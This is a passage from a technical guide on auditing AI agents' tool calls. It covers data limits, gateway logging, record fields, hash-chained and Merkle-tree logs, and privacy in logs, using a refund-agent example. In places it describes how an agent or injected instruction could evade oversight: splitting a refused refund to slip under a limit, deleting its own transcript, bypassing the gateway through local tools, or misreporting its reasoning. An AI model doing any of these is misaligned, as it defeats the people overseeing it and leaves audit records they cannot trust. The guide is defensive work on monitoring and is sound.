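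In the experiments, agents sometimes did worse with less data and sometimes with more. Medical answers in *MedPriv-Bench* were less useful with one passage than with three, and GPT-4o completed about 15% fewer normal tasks with the AgentDojo filter. In CI-Work, however, the agents conveyed less of the essential information when each task contained more entries. The firm therefore has to find the best limit for each type of task.

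### Choosing a limit

*PrivacyPeek* includes an item in a task's minimum scope only if the agent can't complete the task correctly without it. The firm can apply this test to past cases before it builds anything.

Suppose a firm reviews 1,000 past refunds to decide how many orders its agent may retrieve for each one. In 960, the employee needed only the refunded order. In another 35, the employee needed two to four orders because the customer had returned several items. The last five were complicated disputes that required more than four. A limit of one order would block 40 refunds, while a limit of four would block only five. The firm might allow one order by default and up to four when ordinary code confirms that they belong to the same customer. The five disputes can go to a person.

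The company should then run the agent on a set of test cases at several data limits and measure how many tasks it completes correctly, how many wrong actions it takes, and how much unneeded data enters the context at each limit. Counting completed tasks alone is misleading, since an agent with too little information may refund the wrong customer. Wrong payments should count for more than refusals, which take an employee a few minutes to handle.

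The right limit can change with the model. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a method that searches for the least information a user can disclose and still get a useful answer. The method could remove more with stronger models. The paper covers personal details in users' prompts, so its findings may not apply to retrieved records, but they are a good reason to try a tighter limit when the firm changes models. The firm can also use its logs to find limits that are looser than the work requires.

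Some tasks will need more data than the limit allows. The agent should then be able to request a specific extra item and give its reason, and fixed rules or a person should decide whether to grant the request.

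## Recording each tool call

The £40 refund for the cracked kettle passes through four pieces of software. The program that runs the agent sends the payment call, the gateway checks and forwards it, the tool server converts it into the payment system's format, and a database stores the result. A firm can record the call at any of these points, but none of them has all the information an auditor needs.

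### Four places to record a call

| Recording point | What it can record about the refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The conversation, the model's output and every tool the software runs, including local ones | Calls that a faulty or compromised agent fails to report |
| Gateway | The tool, arguments, rule, decision and reply for each call that passes through it | Local tools, direct connections to a system, and most of the context |
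| Tool server | Each request it received and what it did, including requests that bypassed the gateway | Calls that the gateway refused, and often the employee's identity |
| Database | The rows that any program read or changed | The reason for the query, and usually everyone except the account that connected |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most existing systems record calls inside the agent software. Developers often wrap a tool in code that logs every call to it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) used such wrappers for agents built with development kits from OpenAI and Google. For finished products such as Claude Code, it collected the session files after each run. If a run crashes, a wrapper has already logged the completed steps. Files collected at the end may be incomplete, and the agent may have had time to change them.

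*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that relying only on recording inside the agent is brittle, because companies run many kinds of agent and some may be misconfigured or compromised. It proposes a gateway that records every agent's calls in one format.

The main gap in a gateway's record is calls to local tools. An MCP server on the same machine as the agent can exchange messages with it through the operating system's standard input and output (stdio). These messages never cross the network, so a network gateway doesn't receive them. For example, if the refund agent runs on an employee's laptop that has a local tool for opening spreadsheets, it could read last month's export of customer data without the gateway logging the call.

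*Epistemic Guard* (2026) closes this gap with a separate program that starts the local server, relays every message between that server and the agent's application, and records the calls. *NovaFabric* (2026) includes a similar relay. Both record activity only at the level of tool calls, which may not be detailed enough. A tool that runs arbitrary commands could open a thousand files in one recorded call, and only the operating system's log would list them.

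The refund firm should use the gateway's log as its main record and the database's log as a check on it. If each lookup call runs one query, the two counts should match. If the database's log showed 30 queries from the agent's account and the gateway's log showed only 28 calls, two lookups would have bypassed the gateway.

### Writing the decision before the call runs

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's transcript is often in files that the agent's own tools can modify. An injected instruction could then make the agent delete the record of what it had just done. Moving the file elsewhere is not enough if the recorder still runs inside the agent's program. *Epistemic Guard* notes that the two then share memory and settings. The recorder should be a separate program with its own account, and the agent should have no credential that can change the log.

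*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies the same rule to approvals, which are kept in a store the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker could still steer the agent towards an unlogged route or flood the log with events, and they leave both problems open.

The timing of the entry matters too. Suppose the gateway forwards a payment and crashes before it writes anything. The money has moved, and the log contains no trace of the call. The gateway can avoid this by working in the following order:

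1. It receives the call and gives it an ID.
2. It sends the details to a policy engine, which is software that applies the firm's rules.
3. It writes the decision to the log and waits for confirmation that the log has stored it.
4. If the rules allow the call, it forwards the call to the tool.
5. It writes the outcome in a second entry with the same ID.

A crash after the fourth step now leaves a decision without an outcome, so the firm knows to check the payment system. If the payment system stores the call ID and rejects duplicates, the gateway can also resend the request without paying twice.

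The policy engine needs the arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. The command is routine unless the number is zero, which shuts the program down. Likewise, the refund tool has the same name whether the agent pays £40 or £4,000.

The firm must also decide what happens when the log is unavailable. It should block payments and searches of customer records, but it could let the agent keep searching public help pages. The gateway design in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* still records the time, tool, operation and outcome if a later step that adds detail fails. A refund can therefore proceed when the gateway cannot look up the employee's department, as long as no rule depends on the department.

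### The fields, with a complete record

The table combines the gateway's two entries for the kettle payment into one invented record. Most of its fields appear either in the minimum set that *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) proposes for agent tools or in the sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026).

| Field | Question it answers | Value for the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Times | When did the gateway receive the call, decide and get a reply? | 5 October 2026, UTC: 14:02:11.208, 14:02:11.219 and 14:02:11.874 |
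| Run ID | Which task did the call belong to? | R-7041 |
| Call ID and parent | Which call was this, and which step came before it? | C-4, after the policy lookup C-3 |
| User | Who asked for the task? | Employee E-220 |
| Agent | Which agent made the call? | refund-agent |
| Delegation chain | How did authority reach the tool? | E-220 → refund-agent → payment tool |
| Credential | Which token did the agent use? | T-918, valid only for order 58213 |
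| Versions | Which model, rules and tool were in use? | Model 4.2, refund rules 12, payment tool 3.1 |
| Tool and arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | issue_refund: order 58213, £40.00, original card |
| Data returned | What entered the context as a result? | One item: the payment's status and reference |
| Rule and decision | Which rule applied, and with what result? | Rule 7 (original payment exists, no earlier refund, amount up to £200): allowed |
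| Approval | Who approved the call? | Not required |
| Outcome | What did the payment system do? | Paid, reference P-88120 |
| Error | What went wrong? | None |

The approval field contains "not required" because a blank could also mean that nobody recorded the approval, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent followed the rule.

For a lookup, the field for returned data should contain the number of records and their identifiers. After the surname search, it would contain the number 212 and the customers' IDs. If one of those customers later asks whether the agent retrieved her details, the firm can answer without having stored another copy of her details in the log.

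The version fields let a reviewer judge a call by the rules in force at the time. The sample in *Clawed and Dangerous* also includes a digest (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the information behind the decision, so a reviewer can check that they have the same information. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends storing a digest of each tool's description when the firm approves the tool, since a later mismatch shows that somebody has changed the description.

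Records like this take up little space. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, an entry for an agent's action averaged 711 bytes, because it contained identifiers and digests instead of full text. At 500,000 calls a day, the entries would take up about 356 megabytes daily, or 130 gigabytes a year. The full arguments and documents need separate storage, and agents that read the screen need much more of it, because an auditor may have to see the original screenshots.

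### A refusal and its retry

Later that day, the agent tries to refund £350 on order 61940 without the approval the firm requires for refunds above £200, and the gateway blocks the call. A supervisor then approves the refund, and the agent tries again. The records of both attempts have the same employee, agent and versions as the record of the kettle refund, but with a token for the new order.

| Field | First call | Retry |
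|---|---|---|
| Run and call ID | R-7066, C-4 | R-7066, C-5, retry of C-4 |
| Time received | 15:10:02 | 15:24:37 |
| Tool and arguments | issue_refund: order 61940, £350.00, original card | The same |
| Rule and decision | Rule 8 (above £200, a supervisor must approve): refused | Rule 8: allowed |
| Reason code | approval_missing | None |
| Approval | None found | A-311 by supervisor S-14 at 15:23:50, for £350 on order 61940, use 1 of 1 |
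| Forwarded to the payment system | No | Yes |
| Data returned | The refusal message | The payment's status and reference |
| Outcome | No payment | Paid, reference P-88164 |
| Error | Supervisor approval required | None |

The link between the two calls shows that the agent waited for approval and did not change the request. If it had instead responded to the refusal by making two payments of £175, each would have been below the limit, and a log of successful calls would have shown two ordinary refunds. The refused entry for £350 just before them would have revealed the attempt to get round the rule. The firm could then have applied the limit to the total refunded on an order.

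Recording a fixed reason code for each refused call lets the firm count refusals by cause. *OpenPort Protocol* uses separate codes for calls outside the agent's permissions and calls that exceed a rate limit. A sudden rise in permission refusals may indicate an injection, while a rise in rate-limit refusals is more likely to come from a busy day or an agent stuck in a loop.

The approval also needs a count of how often the agent has used it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents could repeat an approved action when they retried or resumed after a crash, because each attempt received a new single-use token. The remedy was to have the system that issued the approval keep a permanent count of its uses.

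A retry by the agent is different from a repeated network request. After the refusal, the agent decided again to call the tool, so the retry has a new call ID. If the connection fails while the gateway is sending a payment, the software may send the same call again, and the log should treat this as a second attempt at one call. *NovaFabric* records both calls and network requests but counts only the calls, since one call can produce several requests. The MCP request ID cannot link these attempts, because the client must use a new one when it repeats a lost request (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The firm therefore needs its own call ID.

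### Linking calls across agents

A reviewer can find all four calls in the kettle refund by searching for one run ID. If the refund agent passes the payment to a separate finance agent with its own runs, that search will miss the finance agent's calls. The log therefore needs an entry for the handover that records the sender, the recipient, the task and the permissions passed on. The entries for the finance agent's calls can then include the handover's ID, so a reviewer can trace them back to the employee.

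MCP now has standard fields for part of this. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that one trace can follow a tool call from the application to the server and on to any system the server calls. A trace is a set of timed entries that share an ID and are arranged to show which operation started which.

A trace can show that the refund agent called the finance agent, which then made the payment, but not whether the employee had authorised the payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore use one graph to follow authority from the user to the tool and another to follow information from its source to the action. Either graph can branch and merge, so a single list of names may not be enough to record it.

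If a payment began with an injected instruction, the authority graph might still look normal, with the employee delegating to the refund agent and the refund agent delegating to the finance agent. The information graph would show that the payment details came from a stranger's email. A log needs both graphs to distinguish this payment from a legitimate one.

The gateway should link each result to its call with an ID that the gateway assigns, rather than rely on source information in the result. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed agents' logs through a monitor. One planted line of text defeated a simple check of where information came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that produced it prevented this.

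Each run and handover also needs a start entry and an end entry. Nian and colleagues note that when a log contains no trace of a phase, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the phase never happened or nobody recorded it. A start entry without an end entry at least shows that something is missing.

Products may record only part of such a trail. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, the tool from their tests, records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the delegation chain behind it.

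### Changes to the context between calls

The model selects each call based on its context, which the surrounding software may change between calls. For example, the software may summarise a long conversation, save facts for a later run or restore an earlier state after an error. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight ways information moves through an agent system, only one of which is an agent's action, and recommend a log entry for each.

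Suppose a customer reports that someone has broken into her email account, and the employee tells the agent not to write to it. The conversation grows long, the software summarises it, and the summary omits the instruction. The agent then sends the refund confirmation to the compromised account. The log entry for that call looks correct because the address matches the one on the customer's record. A reviewer could find the cause if the log also had an entry for the summary, with the employee's instructions before and after it and a link to the full conversation. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

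An agent's memory can make a claim seem more authoritative than it is. A customer might write that loyal customers don't need approval for refunds. If the agent saves the claim and later merges it with other memories, the fact that it came from a customer may disappear, and a later run could treat it as company policy. In another study, merging memories removed information that limited a claim's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The log entry for each saved memory should therefore include its source and how far the agent may rely on it.

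Restoring an agent to an earlier state rewinds the conversation but does not reverse a payment made since then. It may also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. The log entry for the restoration should identify the restored state and list any actions that remain in effect. The server that runs the model may also retain data from the abandoned steps. In one study, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the model's input.

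Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone detected 20 of the 120 faults (16.7%). The full set of entries detected 118 (98.3%), with no false alarms.

This comparison favours their design. They planted 20 faults of each of six types, chosen to match the changes their software records. Most of these types leave little or no trace in a list of tool calls, so the results do not show that ordinary logs miss five faults out of six in real companies. The results are more informative about which log entries help most in finding the step where a fault began. The full log identified that step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Removing the fields that trace each piece of text to its source reduced this to 48.3%, a larger drop than for any other group of fields they removed.

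The refund firm needs few of these entries if it clears the agent's context after each case and gives it no lasting memory, while a firm whose agent works on one project for weeks needs most of them.

### What the model's reasoning adds

Many models generate written reasoning before they call a tool, and an investigator can use it as a lead. If the reasoning mentions a request to send a copy to another address, the investigator can look for that request in the complaint.

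As with the bank's letter of credit, the reasoning does not prove what caused the call. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have ordinary software write the audit records.

The call record can expose some false explanations. If the agent's reasoning refers to a photograph of the cracked kettle, but the log has no record of the agent opening it, the stated reason cannot be right. If the agent did open the photograph, the explanation is possible, but the agent might have paid anyway. An investigator could run the task several times without the photograph, using a dummy payment tool, to see whether the agent still tries to pay. The results would be evidence of how the model tends to behave, but could not establish what happened in the original run. The firm should therefore keep the reasoning in a separate field, labeled as model output.

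### Log formats in current products

MCP has a logging feature, but it is not an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes how a server can send the client messages such as "Connection failed", with a severity level and any data the developer chooses. While handling a request, the server may send these messages only if the client asked for them in that request, and even then it doesn't have to. The messages must not contain personal identifying information, so they are unsuitable for recording which customer's data a search returned.

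The July version of the protocol deprecated the feature, and nothing within the protocol replaces it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. A page for PHP developers, Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, gives 28 July 2027 as its earliest removal date. The suggested replacements are the server's ordinary error output for local tools, or OpenTelemetry.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, version 1.40 added an entry for retrieval, and version 1.41 required the title of each tool entry to include the tool's name. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the conventions now have their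 own repository but still have "Development" status, so field names may change.

The default settings may not record enough for an audit. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the message history, which includes the arguments of earlier tool calls, is recorded only if the developer opts in. This protects personal data, but a firm that leaves the setting off may know that the agent called the refund tool without knowing the order or the amount. Many companies also set their tracing software to keep only a sample of runs, which is reasonable for finding slow pages but not for auditing payments.

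The conventions also lack some fields that an audit needs. Shah and Kathrotia compared their design with a log based on the OpenTelemetry conventions. That log detected 28 of the 120 planted faults and raised false alarms on 42 of the 120 normal runs. The false alarms came from actions that someone had approved, because the log had no lasting record of the approval. A firm can use OpenTelemetry to carry its records but has to add its own fields for the rule, the decision and the approval.

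Companies that use a hosted assistant depend on the vendor's records, such as those from Microsoft Purview for Copilot or Anthropic's Compliance API. Before relying on these records, a company can run a search known to return three particular documents and compare the exported record with the field list above. If the export contains the question and the answer but not the three documents, the company cannot tell from it what data entered the assistant's context.

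### What Aegis measured

Checking and recording every call takes time, and a check can stop legitimate work. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured both effects with a tool that intercepts each call and sends it to a gateway. The gateway searches the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, such as signs of a database attack, and applies the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent waits while a call is on hold, and the software checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. If nobody answers in that time, a firm should treat a payment as refused.

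Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. The four calls in the refund would take about 33 milliseconds longer, which an employee would not notice. A gateway in another data centre would add network time. *Before the Tool Call*, from APort Technologies, reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the company's own system, but the two set-ups are too different to compare directly.

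Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues assembled these from known techniques, which pattern matching is best at catching. They acknowledge that new variants may get through. Catching a £40 refund to the wrong customer requires a rule that checks the order, because a search for suspicious text would find nothing wrong with it. Aegis intercepts calls through code inside the agent's own program, so it also misses any call that bypasses that code.

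The papers that repeat these results have not replicated them. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, repeats the figures and calls for independent replication. Aojie Yuan and Yue Zhao, two of the three *AEGIS* authors, also worked on it. Shah and Kathrotia quote the 8.3 milliseconds too, but they took the number from the original paper.

Aegis wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, a firm with 500,000 harmless calls a day would have 6,000 of them stopped. Reviewing each for one minute would take 100 hours of staff time a day. The estimate of 6,000 is imprecise because the sample had only six errors. Even if the test calls resemble the firm's own, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,200 to 13,000 stopped calls a day.

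The filter's error rate may differ for a firm's own calls. All six errors were legitimate database queries containing conditions joined by "OR", which also appear in some attacks. The refund agent would not trigger this error because its tools accept order numbers, not queries. An analyst's agent that writes database queries all day could have a much higher error rate. Either firm can measure its own rate by first running the filter without blocking anything and counting the harmless calls it would have stopped.

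## Protecting the log and the personal data in it

Suppose a customer complains about the surname search that returned 212 records, and an administrator edits the log entry to show only one. In an ordinary database table, the edited entry looks like any other. A firm that wants to use its log as evidence has to make such changes detectable. It also has to avoid filling the log with the customer data it is trying to protect.

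### From an editable table to a signed chain

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, the lowest being an editable table. The next level is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being deleted or reordered. It works as long as nobody can turn the restriction off, but an auditor who receives a copy of the log cannot tell from the entries whether anyone has turned it off.

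A hash chain lets the auditor check the entries themselves. Each entry gets a digest that depends on the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, h_i is its digest, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous digest.

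The table shows three entries with invented digests, shortened to four characters. The administrator has changed 212 to 1 in the second entry.

| Entry | Content | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lookup, one record returned | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Surname search, 212 records returned (now 1) | 9c07 | 71d8 |
| 3 | Refund of £40.00 | e35b | 0b6e |

An auditor who recomputes the second digest gets 71d8 instead of 9c07, which reveals the edit. If the administrator replaces the stored 9c07 with 71d8, the third digest no longer matches, because the gateway computed it from 9c07. To hide the change, the administrator would also have to recompute every later digest.

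Both sides must hash exactly the same bytes. Two programs may write the same JSON entry with its fields in a different order, which would change the digest and cause a false alarm. The firm should therefore choose one way of writing entries before it starts the chain.

Checking a chain takes little time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small Python library that took about 22 microseconds to record an entry and 1.21 seconds to verify 100,000 of them. Verification time grew in proportion to the number of entries, so at that rate a firm with 500,000 calls a day could check one day's log in about six seconds and half a year's in under 20 minutes.

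Signed entries are the highest of the four levels. The gateway signs each entry or batch with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature without relying on the firm's systems. An administrator who rebuilds the chain would also need the private key, so the firm should keep it in a signing service that the log's administrators do not control. A compromised gateway can still send false entries for signing, so a signature does not prove that an entry is true.

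### What a chain misses

Deleting the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. If the £350 refund was the last call of the day, an administrator can remove it, and none of the remaining entries will refer to it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed them at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry refers to it. Nakrani detected all 500 deletions in a similar test, but the paper's explanation also depends on the entry after the deleted one, so the result gives no assurance about the end of a log.

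An administrator who controls the whole log can also change the second entry and recompute every digest after it, and the new chain will pass every check. Nakrani acknowledges this limit, and so does Kodathala (2026) in *aiAuthZ*, which describes a gateway with a hash-chained log. In both designs, a complete rewrite can be detected only if somebody outside the system has kept an earlier digest. The same weakness would let a firm keep two valid chains and show one to its auditor and the other to a customer.

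Checking the chain does not reveal a call that never reached the log or an entry that was false when it was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder therefore cannot guarantee that the log is complete. As future work, they suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though a leaked hardware key could defeat this protection. Until such a setup is available, the firm has to compare the log with another system's records.

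### Publishing a digest, and proving one entry

A firm can detect a deleted tail or a rewritten chain by giving the latest digest to an outside party. Suppose the gateway sends the digest e35b and the number of entries to the firm's auditor at 6 p.m. If the administrator later deletes the last entry or rewrites the chain, the log will no longer match the auditor's record. Changes made before 6 p.m. can still escape detection, so a firm that fears quick tampering should send the digest more often.

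With a simple chain, the firm can prove that one refund belongs to the published log only by handing over every entry from the refund to the latest one, or at least their digests. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one digest, the root, remains. A million entries need 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. To prove that the refund is in the log, the firm supplies the entry and, for each round, the digest needed to complete the pair. These 20 digests take up 640 bytes. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one, without seeing any other customer's entry.

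*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the use of such trees for logs kept by someone the auditor doesn't trust. Merkle trees and hash-chained logs already existed. Crosby and Wallach added an efficient way to prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. The logger sends just enough digests for the auditor to rebuild both roots from one tree. If the logger has replaced any of yesterday's entries, it cannot produce such a proof.

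In their test with 80 million events, proving that one event was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, compared with about 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. A firm with 500,000 calls a day averages about six a second, so the prototype was already fast enough.

Crosby and Wallach also stress that someone must ask for the proofs. If it is known in advance that nobody will check a particular digest, the logger can tamper with the entries it covers. At least one auditor has to be honest, and auditors should compare the digests they receive in case the logger has sent them different versions.

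Certificate Transparency later applied the same kind of tree to the certificates that identify websites, recording each one in a public log. *Right to History* (2026) proposes using such logs for the actions of AI agents.

### The measured cost of two designs

The Agent Flight Recorder combines these techniques. For each tool call, it stores the proposed action, the rule check, any approval, what ran and what changed, along with the origins of the context, the code and the agent's authority. It leaves out the model's reasoning. It links the entries in a chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, then chains the trees together:

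R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

M_t is the root of batch t, and R_t is the digest that the recorder publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published digest no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured each layer on 10,000 synthetic tool calls.

| Version | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
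|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured entries with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| The same with Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| The same with a blockchain transaction | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The paper says the full system adds about 48 microseconds per call, but this is the total time to record an entry. The increase over plain logging is about 27 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a payment call takes. The time jumps to 30 milliseconds when the system prepares and signs a transaction after every hundredth entry, but a firm can do this in the background. The extra 240 bytes per entry come mostly from the additional fields.

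These results come from one computer. On five real sessions of a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, the full system added about 14 microseconds. In synthetic tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, although it could detect the forks only by comparing them with the published digests. The researchers did not compare it with an established audit product.

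*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a simpler text file with one JSON entry per line and a hash chain linking the entries. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that does not match. The log covers the model's history more than its individual tool calls. It records datasets, training runs, deployments and human decisions, including who approved a model for release. For the refund agent, such a log could show who approved the model behind a wrong payment, and on what conditions.

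The paper claims "modest overhead" but reports no measurements of delay or storage. It also claims that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if a copy of the latest digest is kept outside the chain. The paper mentions external timestamping as an option, but a firm that adopts the design should treat it as necessary.

### When a public ledger is worth using

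A firm can publish a digest on a public ledger, write it to a storage account with a separate administrator, send it to an auditor, or pay a timestamping service to sign it.

Using the ledger can be inexpensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a digest for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. At 500,000 calls a day, that is about $11.50 a day, compared with about $34,400 on Ethereum itself. The estimates combine usage measured on a test network with assumed prices, so the real cost could differ considerably.

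The stronger objection is that most firms do not need a ledger. A ledger lets people check a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. If the refund firm only needs to convince its own management and its regular auditor, they can agree on a place to keep the digests. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor.

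A separate store can also hold a full copy of the log, whereas the recorder puts only digests on the ledger. If an attacker destroys the log, the digests prove that it existed but cannot restore the entries. A ledger also does not force the firm to publish digests on time, so someone outside the firm has to watch for missing ones.

A ledger is useful when two organisations dispute what an agent did and have no neutral party in common. For example, one company's agent might delegate a purchase to another company's agent, and each company might later accuse the other of rewriting its log. Companies with a contract can name a timestamping service in it, so a ledger is mainly useful to companies that deal with each other without a contract. The refund firm would do better to keep a copy of its log in write-once storage under a different administrator and send its auditor a signed digest every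 hour.

### The log as a second copy of the data

Nobody can alter a well-protected log without detection, which also makes personal data in it harder to remove. If the gateway stores the complete result of the surname search, the log contains the details of 212 customers. Deleting a customer from the database leaves her details in the log, where security staff, developers and the supplier of the logging software may be able to read them. Over several months, the log could become a larger collection of customer data than any agent session was allowed to retrieve.

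The table compares five ways to reduce this risk.

| Method | What an investigator can still establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Which agent retrieved which records, when and under which rule | Nobody can read what an email disclosed |
| Redacted text | The general course of the task | The filter may miss personal details or remove the evidence |
| Reference to a version of the source item | Exactly what the agent read, if the source keeps old versions | The reference is useless once the source deletes that version |
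| Encrypted content with a separate key | Everything, until the firm destroys the key | Anyone who obtains the key can read the content |
| Digest of the content | Whether a document produced later is the same one | It cannot restore the content, and short values are easy to guess |

The firm can use different methods for different records. For the refund, the log needs only metadata for the order lookup and a reference, such as "refund policy, version 12", for the policy lookup. Storing a digest with the reference, as Nakrani's library allows, lets an investigator confirm that a later copy is the text the agent read. An investigator looking for an injected instruction or a disclosure needs the exact words of the customer's complaint and the agent's email. The firm can log both in full, encrypt them and keep the keys elsewhere.

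Personal data has to be redacted before the gateway computes an entry's digest, because removing a name afterwards would break the chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends favoring metadata over raw text in the log and redacting what remains. Its sample software records digests of each request and response, with an optional short preview that it can redact by default. For screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only the relevant part or blurring personal details before storage.

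### Why a plain digest can give away an identifier

A digest does not conceal its input if the input has few possible values. Suppose the log contains the SHA-256 digest of a customer's nine-digit account number. There are only one billion such numbers, so anyone with a copy of the log can hash each one until a digest matches. At ten million guesses a second, trying all of them takes 100 seconds. A longer digest would not help, because the attacker is guessing the account number.

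Adding a random value, known as a salt, to each number before hashing it prevents an attacker from using one precomputed list of digests for every entry. If the salt is stored in the same entry, however, the attacker can still try a billion numbers for that entry in the same 100 seconds.

A keyed hash, such as HMAC, also takes a secret key as input. An attacker without the key cannot test a guess at an account number, because the digest depends on the key. A random 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, too many to try. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The key must not be in the log or on a machine that the log's readers can use.

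A keyed hash still gives the same result each time for the same customer. This helps an investigator find every call that involved the customer's account, but it also lets other readers see that the entries concern one person. If the firm changes the key each month, readers can link a customer's entries only within a month, while an investigator with the old keys can still search the whole log. Anyone with the key and the log can recover the account numbers by guessing, as with a plain hash.

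### Erasing content without breaking the chain

A firm can erase logged content without breaking the log's hash chain if it encrypts the content, stores it separately, and includes only a digest of it in the chain. When the firm destroys the key, nobody can read the content, but every digest still matches. Kodathala's gateway instead deletes the encrypted content and keeps the log entry. Deletion is safer if the firm can reach every copy, while destroying the key also covers copies in old backups.

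How the firm creates its keys determines what it can erase. The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. During an audit, the firm can therefore release the keys for three entries out of 1,000 without exposing the other 997. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that deleting an entry's key is not enough to erase the entry, because the software can derive the key again from the batch key. By their formula, the software can also derive the batch key again from the master secret, so destroying the batch key achieves little while the firm still has that secret. A batch of 100 calls may also concern dozens of customers, only one of whom has asked for erasure.

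A separate random key for each customer would suit the refund firm better. For the surname search, the gateway would encrypt each of the 212 customers' details with that customer's own key. To erase one customer's data, the firm would delete her key and any backups of it, and the other 211 records would remain readable. But the firm would have to manage up to 40,000 keys, and accidentally losing one would destroy evidence.

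The digest in the chain may still reveal erased content. The Agent Flight Recorder hashes the unencrypted content, so if that content was only an account number, someone could recover it by hashing guesses until one matched, even after the encryption key is gone. Hashing the encrypted content instead would prevent this, as would using a keyed hash and destroying its key.

### Minimisation, retention and the storage bill

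The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in a log just as it does in a customer database, and Britain has a similar law. A firm may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask a firm to erase their data, though it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim.

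A firm therefore needs a reason to store each field. Proving which customers' records an agent opened is a good reason to store those customers' identifiers, but a possible future use would be a poor reason to store 212 addresses. Keyed hashes and encrypted text remain personal data for a firm that has the keys, so the firm still needs a deletion date for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as erasure depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still identify someone. They make no legal claim for their design.

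Different parts of the log can have different lifetimes. The refund firm might delete the text of complaints and emails after 60 days unless a dispute is open, and keep the metadata for as long as a law or contract requires. If it starts a new chain each day, it can delete a whole day's log when the retention period ends and keep only the final digest. Crosby and Wallach describe a finer method, in which the logger deletes selected old events and proves that it deleted only those an agreed rule allowed.

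Storage is easy to calculate. Suppose a firm makes 500,000 calls a day and keeps the records for 183 days, or about six months. With 2 kilobytes per call, which is enough for metadata, references and short arguments, the log takes up:

500,000 × 2 KB × 183 = 183 GB

If each entry contains full inputs and results and averages 40 kilobytes, the total is about 3.7 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the smaller log would cost less than $4 a month to store and the larger one about $73. Search indexes and extra copies would increase both figures, but even several times $73 is a small sum for a company of this size, so privacy is a much better reason than cost to keep the entries short.

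### Employees in the log, and who may read it

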